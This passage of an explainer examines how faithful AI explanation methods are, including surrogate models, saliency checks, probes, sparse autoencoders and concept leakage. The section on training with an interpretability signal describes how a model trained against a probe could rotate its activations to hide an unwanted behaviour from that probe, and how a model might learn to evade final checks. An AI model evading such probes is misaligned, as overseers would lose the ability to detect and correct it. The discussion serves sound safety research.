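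It also works poorly for mistakes that the surrogate doesn't share. When the target was wrong, the two models agreed on the most influential sentence in 66 to 80 per cent of the top-third prompts if Qwen made the same mistake, but in only 40 to 49 per cent if Qwen was right. Suppose an applicant believes that a closed model wrongly rejected her. If the open model would have approved her application, its explanation is least reliable in the case she wants to contest.

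### A study with more than 90 per cent fidelity

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, where explanations from small models achieve over 90 per cent of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own explanations. They want to reduce the cost of methods such as LIME, which needs about 1,000 queries per input in their set-up. Explaining 50 inputs takes 50,000 queries, which they price at more than $100 for GPT-4o. They would instead run those queries on a cheap model, or *proxy*, and use its explanation for the expensive one.

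They screen the proxy in two stages:

1. For a new task, they compare the proxy's explanations with the target's own on up to 50 inputs. A statistical test has to show that the proxy's explanations are at least 90 per cent as good on average.
2. For each later input, they check whether the two models give the same answer. If not, they pay for an explanation from the target.

This procedure cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o by up to about 88 per cent. When the first stage accepted a proxy, that decision was correct 98.9 per cent of the time on average.

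"Fidelity" has a different meaning here. Liu and colleagues take the linear model that LIME fits to the proxy, and use it to predict the target's answers on altered copies of the input. If $g_S$ is that linear model and $Z$ the set of copies, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} \mathbb{1}\bigl[g_S(z) = f_T(z)\bigr],$$

where $f_T(z)$ is the target's answer. They then compare this score with what the target's own explanation achieves. If the proxy's explanation predicts 80 per cent of the target's answers and the target's own predicts 88 per cent, the relative fidelity is $80/88$, or 91 per cent.

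The score uses altered inputs, so it is a stricter test than agreement on past records. The surrogate that approved homeowners would fail it. If the altered copies contain all four combinations of income and home ownership equally often, an explanation based on ownership predicts only half of the target's decisions.

But the score can also overstate how good an explanation is. If the four combinations are again equally common, the model that approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor approves three-quarters of applicants. An explanation that always predicts approval therefore scores 75 per cent without identifying either feature. More generally, when an answer rarely changes, an explanation can predict it well and still be wrong about what would change it.

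The raw scores also vary a lot between tasks. On film-review sentiment, explanations from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen predicted GPT-4o's answers for 89 per cent of altered inputs. On high school chemistry questions, they predicted only 59 per cent, or 73 per cent after the researchers left out questions on which the two models disagreed. Each open model's explanations predicted that model's own answers to the chemistry questions 86 to 90 per cent of the time. If GPT-4o's own explanations predicted its answers about as well, the small Qwen fell short of 90 per cent relative fidelity on chemistry, even though it passed that mark on the multiple-choice questions as a whole.

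Liu and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were useful. They removed worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts, starting with those that an explanation rated least important, until its performance dropped below 90 per cent of the original. On chemistry questions, they could remove 49 per cent of the examples by following GPT-4o's own explanations, 41 per cent by following the proxy's, and 29 per cent by choosing at random. They report that, over eight tasks, the proxy's explanations were about 92 per cent as effective as GPT-4o's own.

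However, random removal already achieves much of that. The proxy's explanations improved on random removal by about two-thirds as much as GPT-4o's own explanations did, averaged over the eight tasks. This is still useful to a company that wants shorter prompts, but an applicant who wants to know why a model rejected her application has less reason to accept the proxy's explanation.

### Do the two studies conflict?

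They probably don't. Even their headline numbers measure different things:

| | Chlenski and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compare | Two models' attributions for the same deletions | Predictions from the proxy's explanation with the target's answers |
| Which inputs count | All prompts with usable log-probabilities | Inputs on which the two models agree |
| Which surrogates count | All pairs of models | Proxies that pass a screening test |
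| What a perfect score means | Attributions match up to a straight-line rescaling | The proxy's explanation predicts as well as the target's own |
| Headline result | Median $r^2$ of 0.451 | Over 90 per cent for GPT-4o |

The screening explains some of the difference. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only the BoolQ prompts that both models answered correctly, the median attribution fidelity rose from 0.451 to 0.586. The remaining difference could come from the tasks, the choice of models or the more lenient score, and neither study separates their effects.

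Both studies find that surrogates do better when they give the same answer as the target, and that how well they do varies by task. So a surrogate's reasons often overlap with the target's enough to be useful, but an analyst can't assume this in a particular case without checking.

### Simplified copies on unfamiliar inputs

Open stand-ins sometimes work differently from their targets, which isn't surprising because they are separate models. Earlier research found a similar problem even in surrogates made from the target itself. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) simplified one part of a small transformer, left the rest unchanged, and tested whether the simplified version still behaved like the original.

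The original models were two-layer transformers trained on strings of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They had to predict which closing bracket came next. After "([", for example, the model should close the square bracket before the round one. The models did this almost perfectly, even when the pattern of nesting was new. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, they were right about 75 per cent of the time.

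The second attention layer compares two sets of vectors, called keys and queries, to find the matching opening bracket. The researchers collected these vectors for 1,000 training strings and kept only the few directions in which the vectors varied most. People often simplify models this way because a few directions are much easier to plot and interpret.

With only four directions left, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions often differed from the original's and were worse. An analyst who had studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original performs on new patterns.

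A second simplification had the opposite effect. The original model puts almost all of its attention on one position and spreads the rest over others. Friedman and colleagues restricted its attention to the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original except on very deep nesting, where it did slightly better, so an analyst who trusted it would have missed some of the original's failures.

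The first problem arose because the four directions were the most important ones for the training strings. If a direction hardly varies in training, discarding it has almost no effect on similar strings, but it may matter for a new pattern. The second simplification didn't depend on the training strings, but it still went wrong on unfamiliar ones.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger code-completion models, which they trained on Java and tested on more deeply nested Java and on other programming languages. The size of the gap varied with the kind of prediction. They suggest that it is largest when a model has to use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets, and smaller when several nearby clues point to the same answer.

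This matters for explanations because an applicant who asks what would have changed a decision is asking about an application nobody submitted. If her combination of income, debts and employment is unusual, both her real application and the altered one may be unlike any the analyst used to check the surrogate.

### How a replacement model can skip a step

Anthropic's replacement model copies a language model layer by layer, so it seems more likely to preserve the original's reasoning. But Ameisen and colleagues make its outputs match the original's exactly by adding the transcoder's errors back in, so the match doesn't show that the copy follows the same steps.

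A small invented example shows how it can fail to. Suppose a bank's network flags unusual payments. Let $x$ be the difference between a payment and the customer's usual amount, in thousands of pounds. The first layer computes the size of the difference, and the second computes how far that size exceeds 1:

$$u = |x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad v = \text{ReLU}(u - 1).$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. For a payment with $x = -2$, the network first computes a size of 2 and then an excess of 1.

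Now suppose that the training data contain only payments with $x = -2$, 0 or 2. The sizes are then 2, 0 and 2, and the excesses are 1, 0 and 1. The excess is always half the size. A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to several layers at once, could therefore learn

$$\hat{u} = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad \hat{v} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)\bigr].$$

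This copy matches the original exactly on every payment in the training data. It also needs one active feature for an unusual payment, while a copy with the original's two steps needs two. Training rewards the transcoder for using few active features, so training favours the copy that leaves out a step.

An attribution graph of this copy would show arrows from the payment straight to the excess. The original has no such direct effect, because the excess depends on the size. The copy does the two-step calculation in one step, although every output matches.

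The mistake shows up on an unfamiliar payment, $x = 4$, for which the original computes an excess of 3 and the copy computes an excess of 2. If the analyst adds the error back in, the outputs match again, but the graph still shows the wrong computation.

Intervening on the original is safer. If the analyst sets the size $u$ to 0 after the first layer, the excess for a payment of $x = 2$ falls from 1 to 0 in the original but stays at 1 in the copy. Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs in a similar way.

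The training could also account for such effects. In the original, raising $u$ from 2 to 2.1 raises the excess by 0.1, while in the copy it has no effect. Penalizing this difference would push the transcoder towards the two-step version. The penalty would make training take more compute, and it would only help with the changes it covers.

The same question arises about a real model with Anthropic's shortened graph for the Copenhagen prompt. The graph alone can't show whether the original model's later layers process the concept further or only pass it along unchanged. The short graph omits little if they only pass it along, but it leaves out part of the explanation if they process it further.

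### Checking a surrogate before using it

Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring how well a surrogate's explanations match the target, rather than assuming they do, and measuring it with the same kind of intervention that the explanation is about. The kind of intervention can make a large difference. In a separate experiment on a reasoning task, they replaced the instructions at the start of the prompt and recorded how the answers shifted. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of about 0.84, but their attribution fidelity was close to zero. An auditor who knew that two models respond similarly to deleted sentences would therefore know very little about whether they respond similarly to new instructions.

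The test inputs should also resemble the ones people will ask about. A bank that wants to explain refusals should test its surrogate on refused applicants and on altered versions of their applications. High agreement between the surrogate and the model across all customers could come mainly from easy approvals.

These checks require access to the target, which some people hope a surrogate will make unnecessary. To measure attribution fidelity, the analyst has to change the target's inputs and record its outputs. Once she has done that for a particular applicant, she has the target's own attributions and doesn't need the surrogate's. So for a single disputed decision, the premise does favour querying the target directly, if she can.

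The surrogate is more useful when she has many decisions to explain. She can check it on a sample and then use it for the rest, as Liu and colleagues do to save money. She accepts some risk of error in each case, and can go back to the target whenever the two models disagree or the decision is important. But these checks can only show that the two models respond alike, not that they compute their responses the same way.

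## Are post-hoc and built-in explanations themselves faithful?

An analyst who distrusts surrogates can query the original model, or the bank can switch to one with built-in explanations, but neither choice guarantees a faithful explanation. The argument by elimination requires such a guarantee for the deployed model but includes no support for it.

The same test applies to all three approaches. If an explanation is faithful, it should let people predict the effects of interventions. Suppose an explanation implies that a change to the input will lower the output by $\hat{a}$, and an analyst makes the change and measures a fall of $a$. The explanation passes if $|\hat{a} - a|$ is within the error she is willing to accept. The intervention also has to be valid, meaning that the altered input represents to the model what she thinks it represents.

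A single leave-one-out score passes automatically, because it is just the result of an experiment. The trouble starts when someone uses it to predict an experiment that nobody has run. For the applicant whose high income or guarantor would each have been enough, the predictions from adding up the scores are:

| What the analyst removes | Actual fall in output | Leave-one-out predicts | Shapley values predict |
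|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Income and guarantor | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each set of scores gets one experiment right and the other wrong.

Oh cites a stronger result, a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves. A small example shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be an applicant's income, with 0 as the baseline and 1 as her actual income, and compare two models:

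$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = 3x - 2x^2.$$

Both models give her a score of 1 and the baseline a score of 0, so Shapley values and integrated gradients both attribute 1 to her income in each model. But if her income rises to 1.1, her score rises to 1.1 in the first model and falls to 0.88 in the second. She can't learn from the attribution whether a raise would help, but she can find out with one query. Oh reports that Bilodeau and colleagues also found that methods designed for a particular question, such as perturbing the input, can be much more reliable than general-purpose ones. This supports querying the model, as long as the query matches the analyst's question.

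### Inputs unlike anything in training

Some questions have no meaningful answer. Imagine that every past applicant paid exactly 20 per cent of their income in tax, and that the bank's model computes

$$f = 0.01 \times \text{income} + k\,(\text{tax} - 0.2 \times \text{income}),$$

with both amounts in thousands of pounds. The bracket is zero for every past applicant, so the training data say nothing about $k$, and its value is an accident of training.

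An applicant with an income of 40 and tax of 8 gets a score of 0.4, whatever $k$ is. If the analyst replaces the income with 0 and leaves the tax unchanged, the score becomes $8k$. Income's attribution is therefore $0.4 - 8k$, which is 0.4 if $k = 0$, zero if $k = 0.05$ and $-0.4$ if $k = 0.1$. Each number correctly describes how the model would treat someone who earns nothing and pays £8,000 in tax. But nobody like that applies for a loan, and the number is little help in understanding how the model treats real applicants.

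The analyst could instead halve income and tax together. The score then falls from 0.4 to 0.2 for every value of $k$, but she can't divide this drop of 0.2 between income and tax.

Steerling avoids part of this problem because its training included masked words. But a model that has learned to fill in blanks may infer a masked income from the tax figure beside it. Its output would then hardly change, and the analyst might conclude that the model doesn't use income, even though it does whenever income is visible.

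These failures are accidental, but a model's owner can also game some explanation methods deliberately.

### Heatmaps that ignore the model

A more basic fault of some early explanation methods was that their results barely depended on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a heatmap that explains the trained network should change when the weights are replaced.

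In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it fitted more than 95 per cent of them. The network had to memorise the labels because they were now unrelated to the images. The researchers then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Heatmaps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer, changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmaps no matter how many layers were randomized. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in an image without a trained model.

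With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, stopped matching almost immediately. The formula helps explain why the outline remained. With a black baseline, a pixel's attribution is its brightness times an average gradient, so a black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are. The shape of a white digit on a black background will therefore appear in the heatmap of any network, trained or random.

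Passing the weight test is only weak evidence for a method, though failing it is strong evidence against one. A program could easily pass by using the model's weights to seed a random number generator and drawing a picture from the results, even though the picture would explain nothing about the model.

Test results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, because its heatmaps highlighted the right object and differed from those of a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, a method can highlight the bird without any information from the model, so the images in the original tests may have made it hard to tell good methods from bad ones.

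Built-in heatmaps can be put through the same test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes. Randomising the classifier's weights changed its heatmaps a great deal. This rules out the worst failure, in which heatmaps don't depend on the weights at all, but the heatmaps could still be poor predictors of what happens under interventions.

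### What a probe finds and what the model uses

Methods that read activations have a different weakness because they can recover information the network doesn't use. For example, suppose a network outputs $2g$ and has the activation vector $h = (g, p)$, where $g$ records whether an applicant has a guarantor and $p$ records whether she lives in a city. A probe can read $p$ perfectly, even though changing $p$ never changes the output. Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling, give this as one reason to design the explanation into the model.

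*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of the gap in a real language model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to judge how well it corrected or retracted its own factual errors, and also asked Gemma to rate the same attempts from 1 to 10. Choosing the best of 256 attempts by the probes' scores succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's ratings. So the activations contained information about the quality of a correction that Gemma's ratings didn't reflect. The comparison isn't quite even, because the probes had learned from labelled examples, while Gemma had only instructions.

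The analyst has to change the activation to find out whether a model uses what a probe finds, but this test can also mislead her. If the network encodes $p$ only weakly and most city applicants have guarantors, the probe may rely partly on $g$. Erasing the probe's direction will then change the output, and she may wrongly conclude that the model bases its output on where applicants live.

### Sparse autoencoders and random directions

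A sparse autoencoder is supposed to find the features that a model uses without being told what to look for. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first made artificial activations from features they had chosen. Each activation vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 out of 3,200 possible directions. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these vectors and measured how well each rebuilt a vector $x$ as $\hat{x}$, using the share of variance explained:

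$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}.$$

When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while another design came close to only 3 of the 3,200.

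Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary autoencoders, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, with versions in which one component was random. In one version, the feature directions were random, and training could adjust only when each feature became active and how strongly.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated score for how interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
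| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most troubling because it measures interventions. Partly random features worked as well as trained ones for making targeted changes. A successful change shows that the feature's direction affects the output, but not that the model uses that direction as a unit or that the feature's label describes everything the direction does.

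However, the "partly random" autoencoders could still learn a lot. In the mildest version, training could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which is a large change because two random directions in a space this large are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, but they don't show that autoencoders never find any. TopK's success on the simplest data suggests that the design matters a lot.

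### Do stated reasons help anyone predict the model?

Language models can also explain themselves in words. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such explanations help predict a model's answers to related questions. Three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answered a question about a passage. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted the same model's answer to another question about that passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions.

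| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points, range over three models) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Highest-scoring part of the input, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The word or word fragment with the highest attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |

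Justifications written afterwards hardly helped, though people usually get this kind when they ask a chatbot why it said something. Rewording an attribution to sound more fluent didn't make it more useful either.

Step-by-step reasoning did much better, but much of the benefit was not specific to the model that produced it. Reading Llama's reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's answers, and by 18.2 points on average when it predicted the other models' answers. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage described an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern one was founded. The same fact would help predict the answer of any model given that passage.

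The follow-up questions also don't show whether the reasoning caused the first answer, because Hong and Roth changed the question, not the reasoning. Cahlik and colleagues came closer to testing this by flipping digits in Llama's codes, but they had trained that model to answer from the codes. For an ordinary model's written reasoning, the gain of about six points, which didn't carry over to other models, is suggestive at best.

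### When a concept carries more than its label

Built-in explanations have sometimes passed demanding tests. Gao and colleagues used their circuit for nested lists to predict an error on long lists, which their sparse model then made. But concept layers are prone to *concept leakage*, in which a variable carries information beyond what its label describes.

Consider a company that screens job applications with a concept bottleneck. The first part of the model reads a CV and gives it a "sports" score between 0 and 1. The second part multiplies this score by 2 and adds points for qualifications. After training, the sports scores are:

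| CV | Correct label | Man's score | Woman's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a sport | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Mentions no sport | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If the company checks these scores by rounding them, every label is correct. But men score 0.2 higher than women with the same interests, which adds 0.4 points to their final total, and the explanation attributes those points to sport.

Joint training can produce this because it trades concept errors against better predictions. If the four kinds of CV are equally common, the average squared error of the concept is

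$$\frac{0.1^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2}{4} = 0.05.$$

With a weight of $\lambda$ on the concept loss, the leaky scores give a lower training loss than perfect ones whenever they reduce the task loss by more than $0.05\lambda$. If the company used to favour men, information about gender helps predict whom it hired, so the reduction could easily be large enough.

An analyst can't find the leak by intervening on the concept. If she switches "sports" off for a man who plays football, his total falls by 1.8, exactly as the explanation implies. She has to change the CV instead. If she changes a woman's name and other signs of gender to a man's but leaves the football in, the sports score rises from 0.7 to 0.9, which wouldn't happen if it measured only sport.

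Rounding the scores before they reach the second part of the model would close this leak. It would also discard useful information about how certain the model is, and several rounded concepts together could still encode gender. Leakage may explain some of joint training's advantage in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, though their figures don't show how much.

Steerling could leak in the same way, because its concept activations also vary between 0 and 1.

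### Training on an interpretability signal

A concept layer leaks because training puts pressure on the variable that people later read. The same worry underlies a dispute over Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 proposal to use interpretability tools during training. The company wants to split each training update into parts that match readable features, so that developers can choose which parts the model learns. In its example, a model trained on maths problems written in the style of a pirate gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate, and a developer might want only the improvement in maths.

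Critics object that a signal gets worse once a model trains on it. Let $h$ be a model's activation vector, $W$ the weights of the next layer, and $v$ the direction of a probe for some unwanted behaviour. If training penalises the probe's reading, $h \cdot v$, the model could rotate its activations by a matrix $R$ and undo the rotation in the next layer:

$$(W R^{-1})(R h) = W h.$$

The next layer receives the same information, so the model behaves exactly as before. The probe's output is now $(Rh) \cdot v$, which training can make as low as required. Training would have hidden the behaviour from the probe, and developers would have lost a tool that might otherwise have detected it.

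Goodfire agrees that naive training against a probe fails in this way. Its solution is to run the new model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and apply the probe to the copy's activations. Rotating the new model's own activations then can't raise the reward, because only its text affects it. The new model could still learn to write text for which the probe gives the wrong result.

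Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire tested this on false factual claims. Their probes flagged doubtful claims in Gemma's answers, and Gemma then had to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes, running on the frozen copy, rewarded good retractions and corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate model with web search, supplied the labels for training the probes and also graded the results.

The full system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original Gemma. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors by itself, while 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which also improved what it wrote next, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The original model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections made roughly 31 per cent fewer false claims, so about half of the reduction didn't require training on the probes' signal.

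After training, the probes picked out good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's, which is evidence that training on a signal doesn't necessarily destroy it. The trained model also made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, against 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vague.

However, this result comes from one training run of 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation might change it. Goodfire's own account, *Features as Rewards*, describes it as "only a first data point". The task may also have made evasion less likely, because Gemma could earn its reward by correcting mistakes, which seems to have been easier than fooling the probes. Evasion would bring a greater benefit in training a hiring model if gender helped that model predict the employer's past choices.

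Another objection is that developers need to keep some tools out of training so they can check the finished model independently. Goodfire suggests using lightweight techniques during training and different, more thorough ones for the final check. It concedes that this is hypothetical so far, and that the two sets of techniques may share assumptions about how models represent information. If they do, a model that learned to evade one set might also evade the other. In the hiring example, a company that trains its model until a gender probe reads zero shouldn't offer that reading as proof that the model ignores gender.

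### Explanations as idealised models

The philosopher Will Fleisher thinks we shouldn't reject every explanation that is partly wrong. His main example is LIME, which uses a simple model to explain the original one. Critics of such methods point out that the simple model computes its answers differently from the original and sometimes gives different ones. Fleisher accepts both points but thinks people can still gain significant understanding from the simple model.

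Scientists, he argues, use false models all the time. The ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT,$$

relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature, as though its molecules took up almost no space and never attracted one another. No real gas is like that, and a more accurate equation exists. Students still understand gases better once they have learned the law. Biologists likewise explain why vampire bats share food with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. The false assumptions remove distractions and make it easier to see how sharing pays off in the long run.

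Fleisher sees three similar benefits in LIME. It is simple enough to follow. It sets the influence of unimportant features to exactly zero, so the user knows to ignore them. And it focuses on small changes to the input, which are the ones a loan applicant could realistically make.

This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that a simpler model is useless because, as Rudin points out, it must be wrong somewhere. But simplicity alone doesn't turn a mistake into an idealisation. Fleisher wants people to judge explanations as they judge scientific models, partly by whether their predictions hold. He also admits that LIME and SHAP often disagree about the same decision and that successful uses may currently be rare.

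People who use the gas law also know roughly when it stops working. For the applicant with a high income and a guarantor, LIME gave each feature a coefficient of $\tfrac{1}{3}$, so a user would expect the output to fall by that much if she lost her income, but it doesn't change. LIME's idealisation is a poor guide for this applicant because it fails on the nearest possible change, and an analyst can find that out only by testing it.

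### Explanations as hypotheses

Oh's defence requires less of an explanation. Scientists need only state its limits and test what it suggests. His case study is a 2024 project by Klein and colleagues, who trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin. The best model relied more on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve tissue, and the explanations also highlighted fat cells.

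Klein and colleagues then measured the tissue and found that the clusters of hormone-producing cells were significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes, after accounting for age, sex and body mass index. The measurements support this finding even if the heatmaps misrepresented the model. Oh can therefore defend such explanations without showing that they are faithful, so his defence can't supply the argument's missing premise.

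Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough to justify a claim about the world. Together they can support a candidate hypothesis, which still needs outside evidence. For example, the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark did well in its competition, and the heatmap that exposed the watermark was faithful, but neither provided any knowledge about horses.

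The refused applicant is asking about the model itself, so an explanation can be checked against the model's behaviour. If a heatmap, a probe or a written justification suggests that his debts were the problem, someone can lower the debt figure in his application and query the model again. Even an unreliable explanation can save time by suggesting which query to try first.

### Does this defence also rescue surrogates?

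Fleisher's argument covers LIME and, to some extent, a decision tree that summarises a bank's model, since both are simple models fitted to the target model's outputs. But each needs evidence that its predictions hold when someone changes the input.

ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS shows why that condition matters. A linear approximation is reasonable for some purposes, but if Rudin is right, it may have given the journalists a distorted answer to their question.

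Idealisation is a less convincing defence of using open language models as stand-ins for closed ones. A scientist who chooses to ignore the attraction between molecules has some idea of what this leaves out. But Qwen isn't a deliberate simplification of GPT-4o, so an auditor can't say in advance which differences between them are harmless.

Oh's defence fits both kinds of surrogate better, since a hypothesis can come from any source. An auditor could trace how an open model rejected an applicant's letter, find that it relied on one sentence about a past default, and send the closed model the letter without that sentence. If the answer changes, she has evidence about the closed model, regardless of how closely it resembles the open one.

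This only works while someone can still query the target model. If the bank has deleted its old model, two surrogates may provide different possible reasons for the applicant's refusal, and past records may be the only evidence for choosing between them.
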